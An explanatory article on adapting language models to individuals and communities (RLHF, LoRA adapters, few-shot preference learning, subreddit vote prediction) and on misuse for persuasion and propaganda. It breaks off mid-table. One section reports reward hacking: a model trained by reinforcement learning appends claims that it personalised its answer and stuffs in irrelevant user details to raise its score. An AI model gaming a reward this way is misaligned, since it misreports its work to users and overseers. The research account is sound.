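# Fine-tuning general language models for individuals and small groups, and the misuse this makes possible

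## How a general language model is adapted to one person or a small group

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train the largest models at great expense, then offer the same model to everyone. For a small fraction of that expense, other people can train such a model further to write like a particular person, answer as the members of an online forum would, or argue the line of a political faction. Engineers call this extra training fine-tuning. Personalisation is a broader term for any method that makes a model's output depend on who is using it or who will read it, with or without further training.

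A patient may want a model that gives medical explanations without jargon, and a propagandist may want one that writes a thousand news articles with the same slant. Both can adapt a general model using many of the same methods.

### From predicting text to human feedback

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. At this stage the model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to help. It may well continue a question with more questions, because many web pages do.

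Post-training, the training that comes after pretraining, supplies that tendency. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that made the approach well known. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 in three steps.

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them. This took about 13,000 prompts. For the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, from best to worst, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the data accumulate quickly. On these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between the numbers and the human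 choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A, and σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences in score matter, so nobody has to rate an answer on an absolute scale.

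The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well, subject to a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the same model before this step. KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model would learn to produce strange texts that exploit mistakes in the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

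The objective has an exact solution, given in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). The ideal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses that solution to train the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This makes preference training practical for people without a large laboratory's engineering staff.

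Two results from the OpenAI work matter for small groups. The contractors preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Post-training, which determines whose preferences a model fits, also took far less computing than the original training that gave the model its abilities. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the largest model together used about 65 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training.

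### What one reward does to a minority

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model had learned the preferences of particular people. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, the researchers wrote the instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the team usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, which hid most of the disagreement. Other early projects relied on even fewer people. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) criticise a "tyranny of the crowdworker" and cite an OpenAI project in which five contractors supplied half the data and an Anthropic one in which roughly 20 workers supplied 80%.

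The objective above has one reward function for everybody, which would be a problem even if the pool of raters were large and representative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Perhaps 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for poor students, but the other 20% need the information.

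This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what training would do. Let A be the answer without the grant information and B the answer with it. Suppose richer students choose A in 90% of comparisons and poorer students choose B in 90%. The pooled data then favour A in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05 points in favour of A. Suppose reinforcement learning then runs with β = 0.25, starting from a model that gives A and B equally often.

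| Whose comparisons train the reward model | r(A) − r(B) | Share of answers that omit the grant after training |
|---|---|---|
| Richer students only | 2.20 | 99.98% |
| Everyone, pooled | 1.05 | 98.5% |
| Poorer students only | −2.20 | 0.02% |

A fifth of the users get the answer they need 1.5% of the time. The pooled model gives the majority's answer almost every time because the exponential in the solution magnifies any lead that answer has in the pooled reward. A larger β would reduce this effect, but it would also weaken training on every other question.

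Training on pooled comparisons also ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to such comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average probability of beating the other answers. If omitting the grant benefits each richer student by 1 unit and harms each poorer one by 10, the average student is 1.2 units worse off, but the vote still favours omitting it. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) collects later results in which other assumptions, or a reweighted loss, make the training follow majority rule more closely. The poorer students would still lose under majority rule. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, has the same problem, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement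 Learning For Economics* (2026).

Experiments show that a reward model trained on two groups with conflicting tastes can predict the smaller group's choices poorly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play two such groups of annotators and trained a single reward model on both. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, and when it was ten times as large, to 42%, both below chance. Accuracy for the larger group stayed near 72%. Simulated annotators hold their preferences more consistently than people do, so the size of the drop may differ in a real population.

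Pooling people's preferences has some advantages. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of their contractors and tested them on the rest, accuracy fell only from 72% to 70%, so people recruited and instructed in similar ways do share many preferences. Pooling also averages out individual mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a reward model built for that rater alone would keep this weakness. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, nevertheless argues that personalisation can serve minorities better without making anyone else worse off. This is persuasive for length, tone or technical depth, but much less so for matters of fact, where an answer can please its reader and still be false.

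One response is to seek a fairer compromise. Chakraborty and colleagues sorted users into groups by their choices, fitted a reward model to each group, and then trained one language model to raise the score of whichever group was currently worst served. When GPT-4 judged answers on one of their datasets by the smaller group's standards, it preferred this model's answers to the untrained model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on a reward that pooled the groups ten to one. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) improves on the method for minorities as small as 1%. But everyone still receives the same model. Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that different groups could have different models.

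### The prompt, the weights and the reward model

Information about a person or a group can enter the system in three places, of which the prompt is the easiest. A user, or the company running the service, writes a standing instruction ("I am a nurse; keep answers short") that the software places before every conversation. In a more elaborate version, called retrieval, the software stores the user's emails or past chats, searches them at each question and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats retrieval as a separate family of methods, though both methods supply the information as text in the prompt. Neither changes the model, and deleting the text undoes the personalisation.

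Prompts can now be much longer. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, noted that Google DeepMind had extended the amount of text a model can take in to 10 million tokens, enough for a whole user profile. According to Gârbacea, prompts still have limits, because long histories need summarising, which loses detail, and an instruction changes the surface of an answer more easily than the reasoning beneath it.

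Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than prompting does, because it alters the weights. A forum can fine-tune a model on its members' posts, or a person can fine-tune one on their own letters, and the model then writes in that style without any instruction. This takes training time and requires either an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and alter, or a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. The result is also hard to inspect, because people can't read a few million altered numbers to learn what somebody wanted from the model, as they could with a prompt.

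The reward model can also be personalized. Each person or type of person i gets a separate function r_i instead of sharing one r, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies to each as before. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) writes this as r_i(x, y) = φ(x, y)·θ_i. The list φ describes an answer by features that are the same for everyone, such as its length or formality, and θ_i records how much person i cares about each. With 50 features, 50 numbers describe a person's preferences, and a handful of comparisons may be enough to estimate them roughly. The personal reward model can then pick the best of several drafts from an unchanged general model, or it can be used to train that model further, which puts the person's preferences into its weights.

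### Why a separate version for each person is affordable

Retraining all the weights of a large model for every user would be very wasteful. The method in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which has become standard, freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Take one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 16,777,216 weights. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every one of them. LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) restricts the change to the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns:

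W_new = W + B·A

The product of B and A has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but B and A together contain only 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. The 16 is the adapter's rank, which is chosen by whoever does the training. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8, which halves the count. B starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the general model at first, and any later difference comes from the training data.

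For a model with 32 layers and two such matrices adapted in each, the adapter has 8.4 million numbers. At two bytes each, they fit in a file of about 17 megabytes, small enough to email. For GPT-3, using an even lower rank, Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would fill 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred adapters takes 354 gigabytes. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. An operator can swap adapters in moments, or merge one into the model so that it runs no slower.

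An adapter can be trained by supervised fine-tuning on a person's writing, by preference optimisation, or by reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues tested adapters on tasks such as summarising conversations and translating questions into database queries, and found that they matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning. Those tasks don't test whether such a small change can also capture a person's taste or a community's outlook, which depends heavily on how much that person or community has written.

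### The people a model serves and the people it targets

Kirk and colleagues define personalised alignment as the adaptation of a model's outputs to an individual user. The probability of the next token depends on the user U as well as on the text so far, written as p(w_t | w_<t, U). This notation does not specify the purpose of the adaptation, and the person who decides which outputs count as good need not be the person whose characteristics U represents.

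In a personal writing assistant, the user's preferences supply the reward and the user's history supplies the context. The user can notice bad answers and stop using it. A campaign that sends each voter a different message gives the model the voter's age, job and worries, but the campaign decides what counts as success. The voter never chose the system and may not know that it exists. A propaganda outlet may not use its readers' characteristics at all. It fine-tunes a model on its own political line and publishes the same articles to everyone, so the model is adapted to the outlet's politics rather than to its readers.

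A commercial model may adapt closely to its users and still serve someone else's interests. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a customer who wants a model that maximises the time people spend on a platform, which is not necessarily what those people want.

Researchers test whether a model fits a group by asking its members which of two answers they prefer, or by measuring how well the model predicts their choices. Neither method tests whether the model can change an outsider's mind. A message that persuades outsiders may not be a result of fine-tuning, since a general model can also write one when its prompt includes the reader's details.

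### Persuasion, manipulation and how to measure an effect

Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do by giving them reasons they can inspect, while manipulation does so by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Many real messages do both. A chatbot that correctly tells a homeowner what a proposed tax would cost her is persuading her. It is manipulating her if it invents the figure, or waits until she is lonely and upset to raise the subject.

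Both definitions concern how the influence works and leave open whether the machine intends anything. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a similar approach in research on AI deception, where some writers count any output that is false or leads to false beliefs as deception, whatever its cause. According to the paper, this approach gives up some useful analytical tools. That loss is tolerable for the people who receive the output, because a false statistic misleads them equally whether or not it was intended to.

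Researchers measure persuasion with randomised experiments. They randomly assign some participants to read a message or talk to a chatbot, and give the rest, the control group, something irrelevant or nothing. They then ask everyone how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. If the people who saw the message average 57 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 7 points. The control group is essential because opinions also shift with the news and from answering a survey.

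Opinions vary widely, so detecting small effects takes many participants. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group estimates the effect to within about 2.6 points, at 95% confidence. Narrowing that to 1 point takes around 6,900 people per group. Comparisons between a tailored message and a generic one need especially large samples, because both may persuade people and their effects may differ by only a point or two.

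This kind of score doesn't measure how a message persuades people. Unless researchers separately check the message for accuracy, a lie that moves people by 7 points gets the same score as a sound argument that does so. Training has the same problem when developers build a reward model that predicts belief change instead of preference, as later work with small models has done.

### Early warnings

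People worried that language models would be used in this way before there was evidence of it. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), published that November, a few months after GPT-3 appeared, lists six kinds of persuasion tool and labels its ideas as speculation. Four of them already had crude forerunners: analysers that test and target propaganda, feeds that select the news people see, chatbots retrained to promote a conclusion, and coaches that advise a human persuader during a conversation. The other two, drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that make an AI system switch sides, were more exotic.

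Kokotajlo expected slow, gradual progress, with defences improving alongside, and gave only a 5% probability that the problem mattered more than AI alignment. He reasoned that language models had made it easy to measure even a person's ideology, and that developers can train a system towards whatever they can measure. A community's chat logs and emails would therefore become more valuable. The community could use them to strengthen its members' loyalty, but an outsider who obtained them could use them against the community. He guessed that larger ideologies, with more money and data, would build better tools, leaving the world with fewer, stronger ideologies.

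In 2021 Beth Barnes argued that short exchanges with a stranger seldom change anything important in a person's life, whereas friends and partners have hours to influence someone, and AI companions, tutors and assistants might come to have those hours too. In one of Barnes's scenarios, developers fine-tune a capable chatbot on a particular in-group until its members find it as funny and charismatic as the best human company. People would then seek it out for entertainment and use it to entrench the religious or political views they already held.

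## Learning one person's preferences from a few comparisons

Reward models usually learn from thousands of comparisons or more, each showing which of two answers someone prefers. An online community can supply thousands of posts and votes to train on, but a new user of an assistant has supplied no data, and few people will make more than ten or twenty comparisons. When Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a single simulated user's choices in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, the model needed over 500 choices to reach full accuracy.

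Because one person makes only a few comparisons, researchers first learn from many other users how preferences differ. They then need the new user's choices only to work out where that person's preferences fall among theirs.

### Shared base rewards and a short list of weights

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, uses the kind of personal reward introduced earlier, a sum of shared features weighted by how much the user cares about each. A negative weight means the user dislikes that feature. The features come from base reward functions. The researchers assume that a handful of these functions cover most differences in taste, and their experiments used only six or eight.

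Take two base functions, and suppose that the first measures detail and the second formality. A user with weights (0.8, −0.5) likes detail and dislikes formality. Answer A has features (1.0, 0.2) and answer B has (0.4, 0.9):

r(A) = 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.70

r(B) = 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.13

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference of 0.83 into a 70% chance that this user prefers A. For a user with the weights swapped, (−0.5, 0.8), the chance is 30%, although the answers and their features are the same.

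PReF learns the dimensions from data, so nobody has to name them in advance. The researchers start with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Each entry is 1 or 0, depending on which answer the user chose. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the few patterns behind most of a table's variation, gives a first estimate of every user's weights and every pair's features. The researchers then train a neural network to produce the features from the text, so that it can also score new answers. They adjust the weights and features together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Without the first estimate, results varied greatly between training runs. A penalty on large weights also helps, since doubling every weight and halving every feature would give the same rewards.

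When a new user arrives, the network stays fixed and only the user's weights need fitting. Suppose the software starts with weights of (0, 0), which predict 50% for every pair, and the user picks A over B. The features of A and B differ by (0.6, −0.7). One step of ordinary gradient training, with a step size of 1, moves the weights by half that difference, to (0.30, −0.35). Both weights already have the right sign, and the predicted chance of choosing A rises to 60%. A single choice is weak evidence, though, because the user in the example would pick B three times in ten.

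After each reply, PReF asks the user to compare the pair of answers for which their preference is most uncertain, given the weights estimated so far. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

### The test on 28 volunteers

When Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on people, they used base functions learned entirely from simulated users. They had asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to play 84 people, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise and formal answers. Then 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's usual reply and a personalised version of it, and did not know that anything had changed.

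Because the researchers could not retrain GPT-4o, they had it rewrite its usual reply in many randomly chosen styles and used each volunteer's reward function to pick the version to show. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent, perhaps because the traits in the simulated data did not include what they cared about.

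The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT, who may well share some tastes. The experiment did not include a reward function fitted to the average volunteer, which might also have beaten GPT-4o's usual reply. The 67% is good evidence that 15 choices can improve on a default answer, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was specific to each person.

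A separate simulation compared learning from choices with following written instructions. It used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot answers and described how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Answers that followed a person's own instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. Answers personalised by PReF won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. The gap may arise because people are poor at describing what they like, but this is uncertain because GPT-4o made the choices, based on each person's profile, and a language model judged the answers.

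### Treating each user as a new task

PReF stores what it learns about a person as numbers outside the language model. *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the person's choices into the prompt and trains the model to use them. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model practises on many small tasks, here one per user, until it can learn a new one from a few examples.

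In each training step, the software samples a user and puts a few of that user's choices into the prompt. It adds another question with two answers and adjusts the model's weights to favour the answer this user preferred. The next user may prefer the other answer to the same question, so the model can reduce its errors only by using the choices in the prompt. After training, the weights stay fixed, and adapting the model to a new user requires only a prompt containing that user's choices. Each choice has two possible outcomes, so eight choices can distinguish at most 256 kinds of people.

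Training of this kind needs far more users than a laboratory can recruit, so Singh and colleagues invented 1,500 personas from combinations of age, gender and place, and had language models choose between answers on behalf of each. Across all their tasks they produced over a million choices. A model's answers to the same question were nearly identical, which left little to choose between, so the researchers first asked for different viewpoints (learn to cook from a video, from a book, in a class) and then for an answer from each. The personas were also too vague to choose consistently, and the same one might favour a vegan cake recipe in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers had GPT-4o add details to each persona until its choices became consistent. Their measure of randomness fell from 0.64 to 0.13, which is like going from a 66–34 split on repeated questions to 97–3.

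A language model judging on each persona's behalf preferred FSPO's answers to those of the original model 82.6% of the time on new questions and new personas. The original was Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion weights. The figure rose to 90.3% when FSPO wrote a description of the user before answering, close to the 90.9% for the original model with the true persona in its prompt. The original model scored 63.2% when it was shown the same choices without further training, which is Singh and colleagues' main evidence that prompting is not enough. But ordinary preference optimisation scored 72.4%, so much of FSPO's lead over the original model came from preference training in general.

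The researchers then recruited 50 people online, balanced by gender and continent, and asked 11 questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to a supervised fine-tuned model's 72.3% of the time. The 68.2% figure is 14 points below the automated result for plain FSPO and 22 points below the automated result with descriptions. This is probably partly because the automated judge applied a fixed description consistently, and the researchers had discarded pairs on which its choice changed when the answers swapped places. People are less consistent, and eight or ten choices can't cover everything they care about. The researchers also didn't compare FSPO with ordinary preference optimisation in this study, so it is unclear how much the individual fitting added for real people.

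Singh and colleagues kept to questions about matters such as travel and avoided political and moral values. They warn that applying the same method to those values could reinforce a user's biases, and they built in no protection against this.

### Better starting points, temporary weights and similar users

Three papers from 2026 each changed a different part of these methods. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the weighted sum of base rewards but changed the weights from which fitting starts. Its method, meta reward modelling, uses two nested loops. The inner loop adjusts the shared starting weights by one step to better fit a user's few choices. The outer loop tests the result on other choices by the same user, then changes the starting weights and the base functions so that the next such step works better. It counts users whose choices remain hard to predict more heavily,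 so that it does not fit only the majority.

Cai and colleagues tested meta reward modelling on real people's choices and found small gains. A single shared reward model predicted 64.4% of the choices of 1,287 PRISM participants, while meta reward modelling predicted 64.9% with an older underlying model and 65.3% with a newer one. On 40 people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, it predicted 69.6%, compared with 67.8% for the shared model. A close relative of PReF, which fits each user's weights separately, predicted only 63.0% on PRISM, less than the shared model with no personalisation. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since weights fitted to a handful of choices can reflect chance.

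They argue that prompting has the opposite weakness. The model stays fixed, so personalization depends entirely on the prompt, and a few choices are not enough to distinguish one person from similar people. On PRISM, a method that wrote a persona from the user's past choices and put it in the prompt reached 63.7%, again below the shared model.

Even meta reward modelling predicted only about 38% of choices for the tenth of PRISM participants who were hardest to predict, which is worse than guessing. This is partly a selection effect, because each participant contributed only about three test conversations, so some would get low scores by chance even if the model suited everyone equally.

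Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found a more specific fault with prompting, which is that a reward model's predictions may barely depend on which answers the user preferred. They gave reward models a prompt with four of a user's past comparisons, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the selected pairs. They kept only cases in which the swap implied the opposite preference on the new question, yet the models' predictions stayed the same 86% of the time. Including the examples did affect the models, in one case raising accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. But accuracy on new questions was only 53%, so the models had apparently picked up other cues, such as which questions a user had seen. Explicitly instructing the models to attend to the labels brought no consistent improvement.

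Their alternative, P-TTT, writes the choices into the network. At certain layers the software adapts one matrix for the current user. These temporary numbers are known as fast weights, and each comparison changes them in one step:

W_new = W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ represent the chosen and the rejected answer inside that layer, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the step size. If a new answer resembles the chosen answers more than the rejected ones, the added term raises its score. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the term, and in tests this changed the predictions 78% of the time. P-TTT also ran about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as prompting, because the choices are no longer in the prompt.

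From four comparisons, P-TTT correctly predicted 61% to 75% of choices, depending on the dataset, and did better than every other method Wang and colleagues tried. But all the users were simulated, and the 75% comes from a dataset with only two types of user. The reward models had half a billion or a billion weights, and larger ones may make better use of labels. Singh and colleagues' results also suggest that training can teach a model to use choices in its prompt. Their training data had far more users who disagreed about the same questions, which may explain why their results differ from Wang and colleagues'.

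The third paper, *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single score with written reasoning. A generative reward model reads three of the user's past comparisons, writes a short description of the person, lists weighted criteria for the question at hand, and scores each answer against them. The criteria can therefore change with the situation, unlike a fixed list of weights. For example, someone may want short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation.

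The system also uses data from other people, much as a shopping site recommends what similar customers bought. It groups users by their written descriptions, finds the most similar ones, and uses their histories to score the new answers again. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 720 PRISM participants and on 131 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. They filtered both datasets to favour choices that personalisation might help to predict, so their PRISM figures cannot be compared with those of Cai and colleagues.

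| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 with a simple prompt | 64.5% | 56.3% |
| o3, told to infer a persona and criteria first | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| One shared reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, scoring once | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| P-GenRM, 32 scorings from the user's own choices | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own scorings and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

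They use the comparison with o3, a much more expensive model, to argue against relying on prompting alone. They suggest that language models do not reliably infer a user's criteria from past choices unless trained to do so. Similar users' scores were at best a supplement. Used alone, they did worse than the shared model. Adding them to the user's own scores gave almost the same accuracy as scoring more often, with 24 scorings instead of 32.

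All three papers address short records of choices. For users with long histories, *HYPERHARNESS* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write each user a small program that retrieves the relevant records, because irrelevant ones in a long prompt distract the answering model.

### How few comparisons are enough

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of past comparisons. P-GenRM predicted 59.8% of the Chatbot Arena choices with one comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. It may take three choices to begin to show a pattern, since one may be a whim and two may conflict. PReF gained more slowly in simulations. Its answers beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Another method, which compresses the choices into a single hidden vector, started at 78% and stopped improving at 80%.

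Between three and twenty comparisons therefore seem to be enough to get most of the benefit these methods can offer. The preferences of earlier users limit that benefit. If nobody in the training data cared whether answers contained worked examples, PReF has no base function for that preference, and no choice of weights will express it. Asking more questions won't help someone who does care until the developers learn new base functions. These experiments also don't follow anyone over time. Cai and colleagues say their method treats preferences as static, although a person's wishes may shift within months.

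### Answers that only look personal

A reward model that predicts choices well can still be a poor training signal. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a written profile of each user and trained it by reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model. The language model began ending its answers with a note that they took the user's background and preferences into account. This note raised the reward a great deal but improved the answers very little.

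One invented user, a robotics manager named Xiaoling, asked for restaurants with a technological atmosphere near an exhibition in Shanghai. Almost none of the personalization in the answer helped her choose one. The answer opened with her name, mentioned her Tesla Model Y, compared a restaurant's ambience to the precision of servo motors, and ended with the usual note about how fully it took her profession and habits into account.

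Such shortcuts arise because good personal answers in the training data often mention the user's details. A reward model that outputs only a number can learn to reward the mentions themselves, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to include as many as possible. Cai and colleagues expect this problem, known as reward hacking, to be worse for a reward fitted to one person, because a reward learned from a few choices is more likely to be wrong than one learned from a large dataset.

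Zhu and colleagues replaced the reward model with a generative one that first writes a criticism and then gives separate scores for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The language model revises its answer in the light of the criticism, and training uses both versions. They measured win rates against GPT-4o, corrected for the tendency of AI judges to favour long answers:

| Training | Win rate over GPT-4o | Average length in tokens |
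|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 51.8% | 995 |
| Generative reward model | 59.5% | 409 |
| Generative reward model with revision | 64.1% | 447 |

A standard benchmark of preferences between answers would hardly have revealed the problem. On it, versions of the two reward models with 14 billion weights were right 78.7% and 80.6% of the time, and the large difference appeared only once a language model was trained against them. Cai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured only how well their methods predicted choices, so their results cannot rule out the same failure. The version of PReF that the volunteers saw is probably less exposed, because it picks among ready-made drafts, which gives a model no chance to learn the trick.

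The remedy relies on AI judgment, with GPT-4o-mini writing the criticisms used for training and GPT-4.1 judging the results. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with three human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. However, the experts were assessing answers for someone else's profile, and an outsider may find a mention of the Tesla considerate when its owner would find it odd.

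### How much depends on simulated users

Learning shared dimensions of taste works best when many people judge the same pairs of answers, but few datasets include such overlapping judgments. Participants in PRISM mostly had separate conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues filled the gaps with simulated choices. They call for a large dataset of overlapping judgments from people.

| Work | Source of the training preferences | Real people's choices in the main tests | Judges of generated answers |
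|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Simulated users | 28 volunteers | The volunteers; AI in simulations |
| Singh and colleagues | Simulated users | 50 participants | The participants; AI in simulations |
| Cai and colleagues | Real people | 1,287 and 40 people | No generated answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated users | None | No generated answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real people | 131 and 720 people | Three AI models |
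| Zhu and colleagues | AI ratings for supplied profiles | None | AI, checked against three experts |

Across all six studies, only 78 people, in two groups, judged answers that a system had fitted to their own choices. About two-thirds of the time, they preferred those answers to ones from models that had no information about them.

Simulated users tend to make personalisation look easier than it is. Each simulated person in PReF has two traits from a list of seven, which is very nearly the structure the method assumes. The clearest evidence is that meta reward modelling gained much more on simulated users than on real ones. On Wang and colleagues' dataset, which has two simulated types of user, it predicted 69.6% of choices while a shared model stayed at chance, a gain of almost 20 points. On the real choices in PRISM, Cai and colleagues gained about one point with it. The simulated types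 disagreed too sharply for a shared model to serve both, whereas the people in PRISM agreed often enough for a shared model to predict their choices nearly as well as a personal one.

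## Fitting small models to online communities and population subgroups

A model trained on a forum's thousands of posts and votes can learn the group's tastes directly, without first training on other people's data to learn how tastes vary. Adapting to a group also avoids some of the averaging that kept the poorer students in the college admissions example from getting the answer they needed. Newcomers benefit immediately because they can use the group's model before they have rated anything.

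Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, call community-level models a "middle ground" between one model for everybody and one for each person. They argue that members of a community share enough values that pooling their noisy individual behaviour gives a reliable signal. But if members disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with outsiders, a group model has the same drawbacks as a general one, on a smaller scale.

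Fitting a model to a group can mean getting it to predict which comments members will upvote, answer surveys as they do, or write like them. A model may do well at one of these and badly at another.

### Predicting what a forum will upvote

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested vote prediction by having models distinguish high-scoring Reddit comments from lower-scoring ones, where a score is upvotes minus downvotes. The 75,000 comments date from May 2016 to February 2017 and come from 15 communities (subreddits), including r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice, r/socialism and several gaming forums. For each subreddit, the researchers took 2,500 comments with scores in the top 5% and 2,500 with scores in the bottom 70%.

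The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Goyal and colleagues trained adapters for two open-weight models with 4 billion weights each, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and prompted three OpenAI models without training them. Given only the comment, the small models scored 0.65 and 0.64, while GPT-4o reached 0.60 at best and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, 0.57. Adding the comment being answered and a description of the subreddit raised Gemma's score to 0.71 and GPT-4o's to 0.62.

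The researchers also read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o often rejected short jokes, in-group references and casual swearing that members had upvoted. In expert forums such as r/AskHistorians, it overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Ranking comments by how little toxic language they contained predicted popularity slightly worse than guessing, with a score of 0.45.

However, the comparison with prompted models probably overstates the small models' advantage. With the plainest prompt, the large models rejected over 80% of the popular comments, but that prompt asked whether a comment was in the subreddit's top 5%, when half of the test comments were. A model that took the question literally would usually answer no. The small models had F1 scores of 0.42 and 0.43, while GPT-4o scored between 0.40 and 0.48 depending on the prompt. F1 combines the share of popular comments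 a model finds with the share of its picks that are popular. Fine-tuning therefore improved the ranking of comments more clearly than the yes-or-no decisions. The comparison also used GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which are well behind today's best general models.

Lin and Wei tested 17 models, without training them, on posts from 6,919 subreddits between December 2020 and September 2025. GPT-4o first wrote a profile of each community from its 50 most upvoted posts. The models then attempted four tasks with the profile as input.

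| Task | Best result | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the reply the community liked best, from about four | 40% correct | DeepSeek-V3 |
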